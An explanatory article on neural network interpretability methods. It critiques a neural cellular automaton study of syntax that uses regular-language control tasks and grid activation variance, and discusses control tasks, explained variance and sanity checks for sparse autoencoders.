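# Activation Variance and Control Tasks: Testing Whether an Ordered Pattern in a Neural Network Was Learned

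## Where order inside a neural network can come from

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. Interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do, relies heavily on activations, which are often orderly. Plotted as points, they may form clusters or rings, or an initially blank grid of numbers may fill with a regular pattern.

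An ordered pattern in a network's activations may reflect something the network learned about its task, or it may have arisen for reasons unrelated to what the researcher hoped to find. A plot of the activations can look the same in both cases. Researchers have several tools for telling the cases apart, including activation variance, which measures how much the activations differ from one another, and control tasks, which the same kind of network should be able to learn without the structure in question.

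### What it means for a network to represent something

A network's architecture and weights determine which activations it produces for an input. The architecture specifies how many units there are, which ones connect to which, and what arithmetic each performs. The weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic, and they start out random. Training then runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, usually many thousands of times. People choose the architecture, the examples and the measure of error, but not what the activations in the middle of the network will look like, so researchers have to examine them to find out.

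Researchers use the word "representation" for quite different things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts these uses into three levels. On the most permissive level, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. On the next level, the information must also bear on the system's goals or come in a format that later stages could readily use. Researchers often check the format with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the activations. On the most demanding level, the state must play a causal role in what the system does. A state can meet the first two standards without meeting the third. For example, a rat searching a maze for food may have brain states that carry easily readable detail about the texture of the walls, even though that detail doesn't affect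 where it goes.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria for representation from the philosopher Harding: the activations bear information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle get the property wrong. The paper accepts something close to the first two and rejects the third. The difference between the first two matters most for judging patterns in activations, because many conclusions are about whether the network uses information, while most of the evidence is about whether its activations carry it.

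### Four sources of order

Suppose a researcher thinks a pattern shows knowledge of grammar. If the pattern would have appeared even if the network had learned no grammar, it is a default byproduct. At least four things can produce such patterns: the architecture, the input, the mere fact of training, and the method of analysis.

The architecture can produce order before any training. Suppose each unit in a row of a hundred repeatedly replaces its activation with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If the starting activations are random digits, this averaging turns them into smooth waves after a few rounds. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) documents a subtler effect in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Even when the weights and the input are both random, certain positions in each layer have the largest activation far more often than chance would predict,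 and a faint trace of this bias survives training. Architecture can also account for much of what a probe detects. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) compares trained and untrained networks on data from particle detectors. A probe on the untrained network did better than always guessing the most common class, and in all 16 settings that gain was larger than the further gain from training.

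Regularities in the input are another source. Suppose a network reads hourly temperatures from a weather station to spot faulty sensors. Its activations will very likely follow a daily cycle, because the temperatures do. A researcher could easily mistake this cycle for evidence that the network has learned to track the time of day.

Something close to this happens with the months of the year, and there the mathematics is known. In language models the activations for the twelve months lie on a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced the circle to how often words occur near each other. To a good approximation, how strongly two months go together in text depends only on the interval between them. Put those strengths in a 12-by-12 table:

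M(i, j) = C(distance between month i and month j)

Each row of the table is then the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table (the patterns that multiplying by the table only stretches or shrinks) are sine and cosine waves. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that simple models learn for each word from co-occurrence alone, encode the strongest of these eigenvectors. Subtracting the average therefore leaves month m with two leading coordinates proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), so the twelve months lie on a circle in these two coordinates.

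Large language models also arrange the months in a circle. At moderate embedding sizes, the circle remained even when the researchers deleted every sentence in which two months occur together, because many other words also vary with the time of year. A follow-up, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), extends the result to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that produces the circle of fifths. Training produced these circles, so the networks did learn them in that sense, but counts of neighbouring words are enough to explain them. The circle of months may well be useful for working out what comes five months after November, but finding the circle is not evidence that a network can do this.

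Training can also produce order that has little to do with the content of the task. If someone sorts photographs into three groups at random and trains a network to predict the groups until it makes no mistakes, the activations in its last layer will probably form three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. These clusters are not evidence that the network discovered three natural kinds of photograph, because the groups were random.

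The triangle is an instance of neural collapse. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) defines this as the activations within each class shrinking towards their average late in training, while the class averages move as far apart as possible, at equal angles. Earlier theory derived the shrinking from a model that leaves out the data. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) included the data and proved that, in a three-layer network, the spread within classes nearly vanishes wherever the training error and its slope are both small, a condition that training is ordinarily meant to reach.

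Training on meaningless labels can also leave order in a network's weights. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, showed that the weights of a network trained on entirely random labels still line up with the main directions of variation in the images. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe networks that learned the hard part of a task just as reliably as the easy part, but whose activations mostly reflect the easy part.

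Finally, the method of analysis can produce a false finding. Suppose a researcher labels each of forty sentences by coin toss, then tests a thousand units for correlation with the labels at the usual 5% threshold. About fifty units will pass by chance, and a map of them could be mistaken for a real finding.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a demonstration of this problem in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained apparently significant brain activity. The paper includes a similar test on a language model with random weights, using 300 sentences from the film site IMDb and looking for activations that correlate with whether a sentence is labelled favourable. Many activations did, and a probe also predicted the labels better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove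 the correlations. The probe's success is not purely an artefact of method, because a random network still passes on some information about which words it received, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had computed the sentiment.

These sources mix, so it can be hard to tell which one is responsible. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 79 vision architectures, all with random weights. The untrained networks shared features with one another far above chance, which the paper attributes to architecture and image statistics together. Those features differed strongly from the ones that trained networks share. Order in an untrained network therefore doesn't show that the order in a trained one is a byproduct, because the two may be different patterns.

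### Regular and context-free languages

Comparing tasks that need hierarchy with tasks that clearly don't helps show whether a pattern is related to hierarchy. Formal languages provide both kinds of task. A formal language is a set of strings of symbols, and the task is to decide whether a given string belongs to the set.

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard ranking of formal languages by the simplest machine that can recognise them. The regular languages rank lowest. A finite-state machine can recognise them by reading the string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in, however long the string is. For example, the language a\* contains every string made only of a's, including the empty string. Recognising it takes two states, one for "only a's so far" and one for "another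 symbol has appeared", and the machine can never leave the second. The language a\*b\* contains any number of a's followed by any number of b's, so it includes abb but not aba. Recognising it takes three states, one for reading the a's, one for reading the b's, and one for a string that has already broken the pattern.

Context-free languages come from rules that can wrap material around other material. Correctly matched brackets are the classic case, and a single rule generates them:

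S → ( S ) S, or nothing

Because S can appear inside the brackets it produces, brackets can nest to any depth. The language of matched brackets is called Dyck-1 if it has one kind of bracket and Dyck-2 if it has two, as in ([ ]).

No finite-state machine can recognise Dyck-1. If a machine with k states runs separately on strings of 1, 2, and so on up to k + 1 opening brackets, there are more runs than states, so two of the runs must end in the same state. Say these two strings have i and j opening brackets. If i closing brackets follow each, the first string is correctly matched and the second isn't. But both runs continue from the same state with the same symbols, so they finish in the same state, and the machine either accepts both strings or rejects both, which is wrong for one of them. This holds for any k, so adding states can only move the error to longer strings.

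The proof depends on nesting without limit. Cap the depth at ten, and twelve states are enough: one for each depth from zero to ten, and one for strings that have gone wrong. (Any finite training set has a deepest string, so this is more than a technicality.)

Unlimited depth requires extra memory, and how much depends on the language. A running count of open brackets is enough for Dyck-1. Dyck-2 requires a stack, a pile of symbols in which only the top one is accessible, so that the machine can check each closing bracket against the most recent one still open. Keeping a separate count for each kind of bracket would miss the error in ([)], where both counts balance but the brackets close in the wrong order.

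The link to human language goes back to 1956, when the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in *Three Models for the Description of Language* that no finite-state process can serve as a grammar of English. *On the Limits of Finite-State Description*, from the same year, states that every finite-state language can also be described by phrase structure, but not every language that phrase structure can describe is finite-state.

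### From an absent pattern to a claim about hierarchy

In April 2026 Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, put these languages to work on a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update repeatedly by one learned rule that takes in only nearby cells. An ordered pattern formed on the grid when the task was context-free, and the grid stayed nearly flat on a\* and a\*b\*. The reasoning that leads from there to hierarchy goes like this:

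1. A default byproduct would appear on every task.
2. The pattern is absent on tasks without hierarchy.
3. So the pattern is not a default byproduct.
4. The pattern appears on tasks with hierarchy, so it reflects hierarchy.

Steps 1 to 3 are logically valid, but premise 1 has a problem. A default byproduct is a pattern that would appear whether or not the network had learned the structure in question, and it need not appear everywhere. The daily loop in the weather network would disappear if the same network read random numbers instead, but that wouldn't make the loop a clock. Step 3 excludes only patterns that the architecture produces regardless of what it is trained on. Excluding those is useful. However, a new training task usually brings new inputs and a new level of difficulty, so byproducts of the inputs or difficulty can also appear or disappear when the task changes.

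Step 4 is a much stronger claim than step 3. Wei predicts that if the pattern is related to syntax, it should recur across syntactic tasks. It does, which supports the idea, but it equally supports any other explanation that predicts the same result, and there is more than one. Recognising matched brackets requires hierarchy, but it also requires counting and relating symbols that may be far apart. Recognising the two regular languages requires neither counting nor relating distant symbols, because a string of a's and b's is in a\* if every symbol is an a, and in a\*b\* if no b comes right before an a. A pattern that reflected only counting would therefore be missing from both regular languages and present on brackets, as observed. The comparison shows that the pattern doesn't appear on every task, but not that it reflects hierarchy.

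"Reflects" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the pattern carries information about hierarchy or that the network uses the pattern to reach its answer. But besides step 4, Wei also relies on a comparison with the table that a standard parsing algorithm fills in, and on experiments that disturb the grid while it runs.

### Two meanings of "control task"

Wei calls a\* and a\*b\* "negative controls". In this usage, the researcher tests the network by training the whole network again on a different task, with the same architecture, and checking whether the pattern reappears.

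*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave a similar name to a different procedure, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the name in the same way. This procedure tests the probe and leaves the network unchanged. The researcher takes the probe's task, such as naming the part of speech of each word, and replaces the right answers with random ones. For example, "dog" might get tag 17 wherever it occurs, and "run" tag 4. Nothing in the language connects those words to those tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them.

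Neither kind of result can replace the other. A probe might fail completely on random labels, as it should, and still read out a pattern that the architecture would have produced on any task. A network might also show no pattern on a\* and a rich one on brackets, while an overly powerful probe trained on that network fits any labels it is given. It helps to name the two tasks separately. A control task is a task that should not need the claimed structure, on which the same architecture is trained. A random-label task is a probe's task with its labels replaced by random ones.

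## An experiment with activation variance and regular-language controls

Wei wanted to know whether a system with no central control could handle grammar, and what its internal states would look like if it could. Large language models produce grammatical text, but Wei considers them too big for anyone to find where the structure forms. Probes don't solve this, because a powerful probe may supply the structure itself. Wei therefore uses a network with only 18,658 adjustable parameters, in which a researcher can inspect every cell. SEAD NCA, Wei's project site, lists earlier papers in which networks of the same type learned parity, addition and multiplication.

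Wei counts a system as processing syntax if it meets three conditions. It must handle something that only a context-free grammar can express, it must respond systematically to inputs unlike those in its training, and its internal states must become organised to match the grammar. Activation variance and the regular-language controls concern the last condition.

### The arithmetic task

The network's main task is to decide whether a string is a legal arithmetic expression. The strings use five tokens: +, ×, the two brackets, and id, which stands for any number or variable. Three rules define the legal strings:

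E → E + T, or T

T → T × F, or F

F → ( E ), or id

An expression (E) is a sum of terms, a term (T) is a product of factors, and a factor (F) is either an id or an expression in brackets. The derivation of id + id × id starts with E, which becomes E + T. The E on the left then becomes id, and the T on the right becomes T × F and then id × id. The rules therefore group the multiplication first, as ordinary arithmetic does. The last rule allows nesting, because the E inside the brackets can contain more brackets.

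### How the grid works

For a string of L tokens, the network is an L-by-L grid of cells, each holding two numbers that start at zero. The cell in row i and column j corresponds to tokens i and j, counting from zero. On the string id + id × id, for example, the cell in row 1 and column 3 corresponds to + and ×. A cell above the diagonal can also stand for the stretch of string from token i through token j, so the upper-right corner can stand for the entire string. Wei reads the answer from that corner.

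All the cells update at the same moment, by the same rule:

h′(i, j) = σ(Wₕ · relu(W₂ · relu(W₁ · [eᵢ; eⱼ; Wₛ · h(i, j)])))

Here h(i, j) is the pair of numbers in the cell before the update, h′(i, j) is the pair after it, and each W is a table of learned weights. The formula works from the inside out:

1. The network looks up a learned list of 16 numbers for token i (eᵢ) and another for token j (eⱼ). Wₛ turns the cell's two current numbers into 16 more, which makes 48.
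2. W₁ takes weighted sums of these lists over the cell and its eight neighbours, giving the cell 32 new numbers. The function relu replaces any negative ones with zero.
3. W₂ and another relu do the same again, leaving 16 numbers.
4. Wₕ reduces the 16 numbers to two without looking at the neighbours, and σ squeezes both into the range from 0 to 1.

Wei doesn't state the widths of 32 and 16, but they are consistent with the network's 18,658 parameters. With these widths, W₁ would have 9 × 48 × 32 = 13,824 weights and W₂ would have 9 × 32 × 16 = 4,608, leaving 226 parameters for everything else. The same proportions fit the three other network sizes that Wei trained.

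The grid receives the tokens again at every update, so it never has to store the string, but it does have to carry information about distant tokens to the corner. Wei describes a cell's neighbourhood as 3 × 3, but each update applies two such filters in a row, so a cell can draw on cells up to two away. In a string of twelve tokens, token 5 enters the grid no closer than five cells from the corner, so it can't affect the answer until the third update. In a string of a thousand tokens, the middle tokens need about 250 updates. Wei found that the time the grid took to settle grew almost in proportion to the length of the string.

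Nothing outside the grid determines which cells to work on first. Wei contrasts this with the CKY algorithm, a standard parsing method that fills in a table called the CKY chart. For each stretch of the input, the chart records which grammatical categories can produce it. The algorithm works through short stretches before long ones, in an order its designers fixed in advance.

### Training and testing

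During training, only one number in the grid has a target: the first of the two numbers in the corner cell. Wei compares it with the right answer, 1 for a legal string and 0 for an illegal one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For a string of twelve tokens, the grid holds 12 × 12 × 2 = 288 numbers, so 287 have no target.

The training strings have at most twelve tokens, and half of them are legal. Wei made the illegal ones in four ways: random tokens, mismatched brackets, two operators in a row, and missing operators. The grid runs for a random number of updates on each string, from three up to twice the string's length (or up to six for the shortest strings), so a network can't do well by reaching the right answer at one particular update and then losing it. Training adjusted the weights about 2,000 times, using 64 strings each time, for a total of about 128,000 strings.

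In testing, the grid runs until no value changes by 0.01 or more between updates, or until it reaches a maximum number of updates. The network classified every test string correctly at the training lengths and at longer lengths up to 1,000 tokens. However, the legal strings in the longer tests were all flat, and the same network fails once brackets nest two deep.

The grid starts as all zeros and settles into a smooth pattern in which cells in the same column tend to have similar values. Wei calls this pattern "Proto-CKY", viewing it as a physical prototype of a mathematical ideal, the CKY algorithm. The pattern functions similarly to the algorithm but differs measurably in form.

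### The other five languages

Wei then trained the same architecture from scratch on five more languages, changing only the training data. Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 are bracket languages with two and four tokens, respectively. NL Agreement has seven tokens and concerns subject-verb agreement, the rule that allows "the dog barks" but not "the dog bark". Wei classifies these three languages, like arithmetic, as context-free. The other two, a\* and a\*b\*, are regular languages and serve as the control tasks.

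Wei's paper doesn't describe how the illegal strings for a\* and a\*b\* were generated. Most of the methods used for arithmetic can't apply, since these languages have no brackets or operators. The choice of method determines how much of the grid the network needs. Suppose the illegal strings for a\* were random mixtures of a's and b's. In a single update, the corner cell can draw on the first three tokens and the last three, and six random letters include at least one b in 63 cases out of 64. The network could therefore catch nearly every illegal string without using the rest of the grid. If each illegal string instead had a single b at a random position among twelve letters, this shortcut would miss half of them. Finding out which method was used will require Wei's notebooks, which SEAD NCA keeps in a public GitHub repository.

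The paper also gives no rules for NL Agreement, so it's unclear whether the sentences nest. Agreement alone doesn't require hierarchy. To check "the dogs near the house bark", a finite-state machine only has to remember that the subject was plural. A stack becomes necessary when clauses can nest without limit, as in "the dogs that the cat that the boy feeds chases bark", where each subject has to be remembered until its verb appears. Calling the language "context-free" doesn't settle whether it nests, because every regular language is also context-free. If the sentences in NL Agreement don't nest, then the pattern did appear on a regular language.

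### Grid variance in the six languages

Wei measures the order in the grid by its variance. For one string, this is the average squared difference between the settled activations in the upper triangle and their mean. A grid in which every cell has the same value scores zero. Grid variance is the average of this quantity over 100 legal strings for each language.

| Language | Legal strings | Wei's class | Grid variance |
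|---|---|---|---|
| a\* | only a's | regular | 0.003 |
| a\*b\* | a's, then b's | regular | 0.005 |
| Dyck-1 | matched brackets, one kind | context-free | 0.101 |
| Dyck-2 | matched brackets, two kinds | context-free | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | legal expressions | context-free | 0.191 |
| NL Agreement | subject and verb agree | context-free | 0.204 |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives slightly different values of 0.0015 for a\*, 0.0046 for a\*b\* and 0.194 for arithmetic. Rounding explains the difference for a\*b\* but not the other two, which may be due to different training runs or samples of strings. Wei doesn't comment on the discrepancy.

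The gap between the two groups is much larger than these discrepancies. Wei describes it as two orders of magnitude. That is about right for a\* and arithmetic, which differ by a factor of 64 in the table and 129 in the text. It is too high for a\*b\* and Dyck-1, the closest pair from different groups, which differ by a factor of about 20. Still, none of the six languages falls between the two groups.

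### Repeat runs and other network sizes

Because training starts from random weights, a pattern could be an accident of one run. Wei trained the arithmetic network with ten random seeds, which are numbers that fix the starting weights and the other random choices. An ordered pattern formed every time. Nine of the ten networks made no errors on strings of 500 tokens, and the other got 93.3% right. The correlation with the CKY chart also persisted, averaging 0.60 over the ten runs.

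Wei also varied d, the length of the list of numbers for each token, with one run at each size:

| d | Parameters | Accuracy up to 12 tokens | Accuracy at 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,210 | 97.4% | 100% |
| 8 | 4,722 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 16 (main network) | 18,658 | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 74,178 | 100% | 100% |

The smallest network does worse on short strings than on long ones, probably because the legal strings at 500 tokens are all flat, while some short ones have brackets. Wei reports that the ordered pattern appears even in this network, and Wei's project page has a browser demonstration of this network and the main one.

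All of these checks concern arithmetic, and Wei reports only one run for each of the other five languages, including both controls. The ten-seed check covers accuracy and the correlation with the chart but not grid variance, so it's unclear how much the variance changes from one run to the next.

### The argument in its strongest form

Wei designed the regular-language test to address the suspicion that any NCA of this type would form such a pattern on any string-classification task. Targeting this suspicion makes the argument stronger because Premise 1, that a default byproduct would appear on every task, doesn't hold for all byproducts but is true by definition of one that any task would produce.

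Premise 2, that the pattern is absent on tasks without hierarchy, rests on the variances of 0.003 and 0.005. These figures would be weak evidence if the two networks had failed to learn their tasks, because a network that has learned nothing might also have a flat grid. Wei reports that both learned their tasks, but doesn't give their accuracy. There is also good reason to expect flat grids here. Pairs of neighbouring tokens determine whether a string of a's and b's is in a\*b\*, and the cells next to the diagonal receive exactly these pairs. The rest of the grid only has to pass on any violation they detect.

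Step 3, that the pattern is not a default byproduct, then follows. One control would be enough, because a single network that learns its task with a flat grid refutes the claim that the pattern appears for every task.

The repeat runs make it hard to believe that the pattern usually forms by default, whatever the task, and that the two controls just happened to be exceptions. Of the fifteen runs (ten arithmetic seeds and one run for each of the other languages), thirteen showed the pattern and only the two controls did not. If the task made no difference, any of the 105 possible pairs of runs would be equally likely to be the two without the pattern, so the chance that they would be exactly the two controls is 1 in 105.

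Wei combines several results to support step 4, the claim that the pattern reflects hierarchy. The pattern recurs in four languages with different tokens and rules. The number of symbols can't explain the pattern, because Dyck-1 and a\*b\* both use two symbols and their variances still differ by a factor of about 20. The pattern also correlates with the CKY chart, and accuracy collapses if the cells swap places at random after every update. Any of these results could have come out differently, and a connection with hierarchy would explain all of them.

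Wei writes that the pattern appears "only on tasks that require hierarchical analysis", and the "only" needs stronger evidence from the controls than step 3 does. If networks trained on regular languages formed the pattern in one run out of four, two single runs would both fail to show it about 56% of the time (¾ × ¾). Repeating the control runs would be an easy way to strengthen this part of the argument.

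The claim also applies only to the grid. Wei trained transformers on the same arithmetic task, and the largest, with 165,953 parameters, handled flat strings of 1,000 tokens just as well. It did not develop Proto-CKY, and its attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, concentrated on a few positions near the start of the string. So even if the pattern does reflect hierarchy, a network with a different architecture can solve the task without it.

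### What a retrained control adds

If Wei had trained only the arithmetic network, its grid variance would still have been 0.191, but Wei wouldn't have known whether the same architecture would reach 0.191 on every task it was trained on. Feeding the network other strings wouldn't answer that question, because it changes the input but not the learned rule. Randomising the weights would show what the architecture does before training, but not after training has pushed the weights towards a useful answer in the corner.

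Retraining provides direct evidence of what would have happened if the task had been different. The control networks have the same grid, blank start, form of update rule and single target as the arithmetic network, but they learn a different rule. Neural collapse is an example of why this evidence is valuable. Someone who saw the triangle of clusters only in a network trained on real categories could mistake it for a discovery about those categories, but retraining on random groups produced the same triangle.

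Training a control takes little compute at this scale, since another 128,000 short strings are enough. A control for a large language model would require a second full training run.

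## What activation variance measures

The contrast between the regular and context-free languages is based on one number per network, its grid variance. For example, if half the cells settled at 0.4 and half at 0.6, each would be 0.1 away from the mean of 0.5, so the variance would be 0.1², or 0.01. A network's variance can differ greatly depending on which of its activations a researcher compares.

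### Variance across cells, inputs and units

Grid variance compares the cells of one grid with each other, on one string at a time.

One can also measure the variance of a single cell's activation across different strings. This variance is zero if the cell always has the same activation, even if activations vary widely across the grid.

A researcher can also pool different units, meaning different numbers that the network computes at the same place. Each cell in Wei's grid holds two numbers, and Wei doesn't say whether grid variance covers one or both. Suppose the first number were 0.9 in every cell and the second were 0.1 in every cell. Each would have zero variance by itself, but the pooled variance would be 0.16, even though the grid has no pattern. For layers with thousands of units, researchers usually avoid this problem by computing each unit's variance across inputs and adding the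 results.

The variances across cells and across inputs are related. Here are the activations of an invented network with a two-by-two grid, on two strings:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| String 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
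| Variance | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | | 0.10 |

The bottom-right entry, 0.10, is the variance of all eight activations together. The law of total variance splits it into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

This works because each activation's distance from the overall mean is its distance from its group's mean plus the group mean's distance from the overall mean. After squaring and averaging, the cross terms cancel, since the distances within each group average to zero. The groups can be the strings or the cells:

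- By string: 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10
- By cell: 0.055 + 0.045 = 0.10

The 0.09 in the first line is the grid variance. The 0.045 in the second line is the variance of the four cell means. It comes from a pattern that both strings share, in which values are lowest at the top left and highest at the bottom right. This pattern accounts for half of the grid variance, and the other half depends on the string.

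Grid variance therefore combines a fixed template with what the network computes about a particular string. A network that produced the same stripes for every legal expression would score high, even though the stripes would contain no information about any one expression's structure. To separate the two parts, a researcher could run the network on many strings of the same length, so that the cells line up, then average each cell across the strings and calculate the variance of those averages.

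### Shuffling the cells

The string id + id × id has five tokens, so the upper triangle of its grid has 15 cells, including the diagonal. Six of the 15 stretches of text are legal expressions in their own right: the three ids, id + id, id × id, and the whole string. Suppose a grid recorded exactly this, with a 1 in those six cells and a 0 in the other nine. The mean is 0.4, and the variance is

(6 × 0.6² + 9 × 0.4²) / 15 = 0.24

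There are 5,005 ways to fill 15 cells with six ones and nine zeros. Every resulting grid has a variance of 0.24, but only one is the correct chart. High grid variance is therefore evidence that the cells differ from one another, but not that they form an ordered pattern. Evidence of order has to come from other sources, such as Wei's pictures of the grids and the comparison with the CKY chart.

Adding a measure that depends on position, such as the average squared difference between neighbouring cells, would help. Two cells picked at random from these 15 differ 51% of the time, so neighbours that differ much less often would suggest a smooth pattern. Researchers could compare the grid's value with those of many shuffled copies, which all have the same variance.

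### The ceiling at 0.25

The last step of Wei's update rule squeezes every activation into the range from 0 to 1. For any number x in this range, x² is at most x. Variance also equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so if the activations have mean m, then

variance ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m) ≤ 0.25

A grid's variance reaches 0.25 only if half its cells are at 0 and half are at 1. The variances for arithmetic (0.191) and NL Agreement (0.204) are not far below this. The gap between the variance and m(1 − m), where m is the mean activation, is the average of x(1 − x) over the cells. At a variance of 0.20, this average can't exceed 0.05, which is roughly the value of x(1 − x) for a cell at 0.05 or 0.95. Most cells must therefore be close to 0 or 1. Activations spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a variance of only 0.083.

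Wei writes that the settled grid looks more like a continuous field than a lookup table. The two are compatible only if the field consists mostly of areas near 0 or 1, with narrow borders between them.

The formula also makes differences among the four context-free languages hard to interpret, because the highest possible variance depends on how many cells are on. For example, a grid could mark every correctly matched stretch of a Dyck-1 string with a 1. For ()()(), six of the 21 cells would be on, and the variance would be 0.204. For ((())), which also has three pairs of brackets, only three cells would be on, and the variance would be 0.122. The more deeply nested string scores lower, even though both grids are perfect. So Dyck-1's score, about half that of NL Agreement, doesn't show that its network learned less structure.

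### What the input forces on a\*

In a legal a\* string every token is an a, so every cell receives the same pair of tokens at every update. The cells also start at the same value and follow the same rule. Differences between their activations can therefore only begin at the edge of the grid, where cells lack some of their neighbours. These differences spread inwards by at most two cells per update, and the cells they haven't reached still have identical activations. If the grid wrapped around and had no edge, its variance would be zero, no matter what the network had learned.

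This follows from the published update rule, although Wei doesn't discuss it. The reported variance of 0.003 is consistent with a small edge effect. A string of twelve tokens has 78 cells in its upper triangle, and a single cell that differs from the other 77 by 0.5 is enough to produce that variance.

A rule could in principle amplify the edge effects into a rich pattern, so the input doesn't make a flat grid inevitable. But there is no obvious reason why training on this task would produce such a rule, so the low value for a\* is weak evidence about hierarchy.

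A simple check would be to run the trained arithmetic network on a row of ids with no operators. This string is illegal, but it has the same token pair everywhere, like the a\* network's input. If the grid stays nearly flat, even a rule that produces a variance of 0.191 on real expressions produces almost none on uniform input, and the a\* result needs no further explanation. If a strong pattern appears, edge effects alone can create one, and the flat a\* grid becomes more informative. The browser demonstration on Wei's project page has buttons for building strings out of tokens, so it may be enough for a first test. Running the a\* network on a grid that wraps around would test the reasoning directly, since the variance should then vanish.

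None of this applies to a\*b\*. In a string of six a's and six b's, 21 cells of the upper triangle receive the pair (a, a), 36 receive (a, b), and 21 receive (b, b). If the network switched on only the cells with mixed pairs, the variance would be 0.249, almost the maximum. The measured variance was 0.005, a typical deviation of about 0.07. The learned rule produced nearly uniform activations from different inputs, so the low variance is evidence about what the network learned. The case that the pattern isn't a default byproduct therefore depends mostly on a\*b\*, for which Wei reports a single run.

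### Leaving out the illegal strings

Wei calculates grid variance on legal strings only. If every cell in a network settled at 1 for legal strings and 0 for illegal ones, the grid variance would be zero on every string. Yet each cell's variance across an even mix of legal and illegal strings would be 0.25, the highest possible value, and any single cell would show whether a string is legal. In terms of the law of total variance, all of this is variance between string means, the component that grid variance leaves out.

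A network could also keep a flat grid for legal strings and form a pattern only when a string is illegal. In a\*b\*, for example, the cell for a b followed directly by an a could set off a change that spreads to the corner. Wei reports that both control networks learned their tasks, and the corner can't give the right answers without changing, so at least part of the grid must respond to illegal strings.

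This limit follows from how Wei defines grid variance, but nobody has reported whether the control networks behave this way. Finding out would require measuring, in each of the six networks, the grid variance on illegal strings and the variance of each cell across a balanced set of legal and illegal strings.

The context-free networks differ from the a\*b\* network on legal strings, which is evidence against the pattern being a default byproduct. That difference would remain even if the control grids showed high activation variance on illegal strings. However, Wei also concludes that the control networks develop no appreciable internal organisation, and legal strings alone can't establish this.

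### Explained variance

In larger networks, the size of a variance means little by itself, because activations have no fixed scale. Researchers often report explained variance instead, which is the share of the total that some description of the activations accounts for:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the description) / (total variance)

In the two-by-two example, the activations have a total variance of 0.10. Predicting each activation from the mean of its cell leaves an average squared error of 0.055, so the cell explains 45% of the variance. The string alone explains 10%.

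The same calculation would be useful for Wei's arithmetic network. Each cell receives two tokens directly at every update, so some of the pattern may just reflect which tokens they are. Predicting each cell from its token pair alone would show what share of the variance can be explained without the rest of the string. Wei doesn't report this share.

Explained variance is also a standard score for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a language model's activations into understandable parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction matches a feature, a property the model represents, such as whether the text is about measurements. High explained variance using only a few directions at a time seems to suggest that the dictionary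 contains the right features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 directions to learn and set to use 20 at a time.

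When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four kinds explained 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest directions for each data point, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200.

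Autoencoders favor common features because training minimizes the average rebuilding error. A feature that appears in one data point out of 100,000 contributes almost nothing to that average, so learning it would barely reduce the error. An autoencoder can also approximate the sum of the features it misses with other directions. It has 32 times as many directions as dimensions, so many different combinations come close to the same point.

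Real language models have no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately handicapped ones. In one version the dictionary consisted of random directions that training couldn't change. Another version allowed each direction to move only slightly from its random start. In a third, training could change the dictionary, but the weights that determine when each direction switches on stayed random. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google:

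| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Detecting a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random switching | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Detecting a concept" measures how accurately the single best direction predicts something like the topic of a text, where guessing would score 0.50. "Editing a fact" measures how well one thing the model says about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, can be changed without changing others, such as which language its people speak. A separate test measured how well short descriptions written by another language model predicted when a direction would switch on. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and the one whose directions stayed near their random start scored 0.88.

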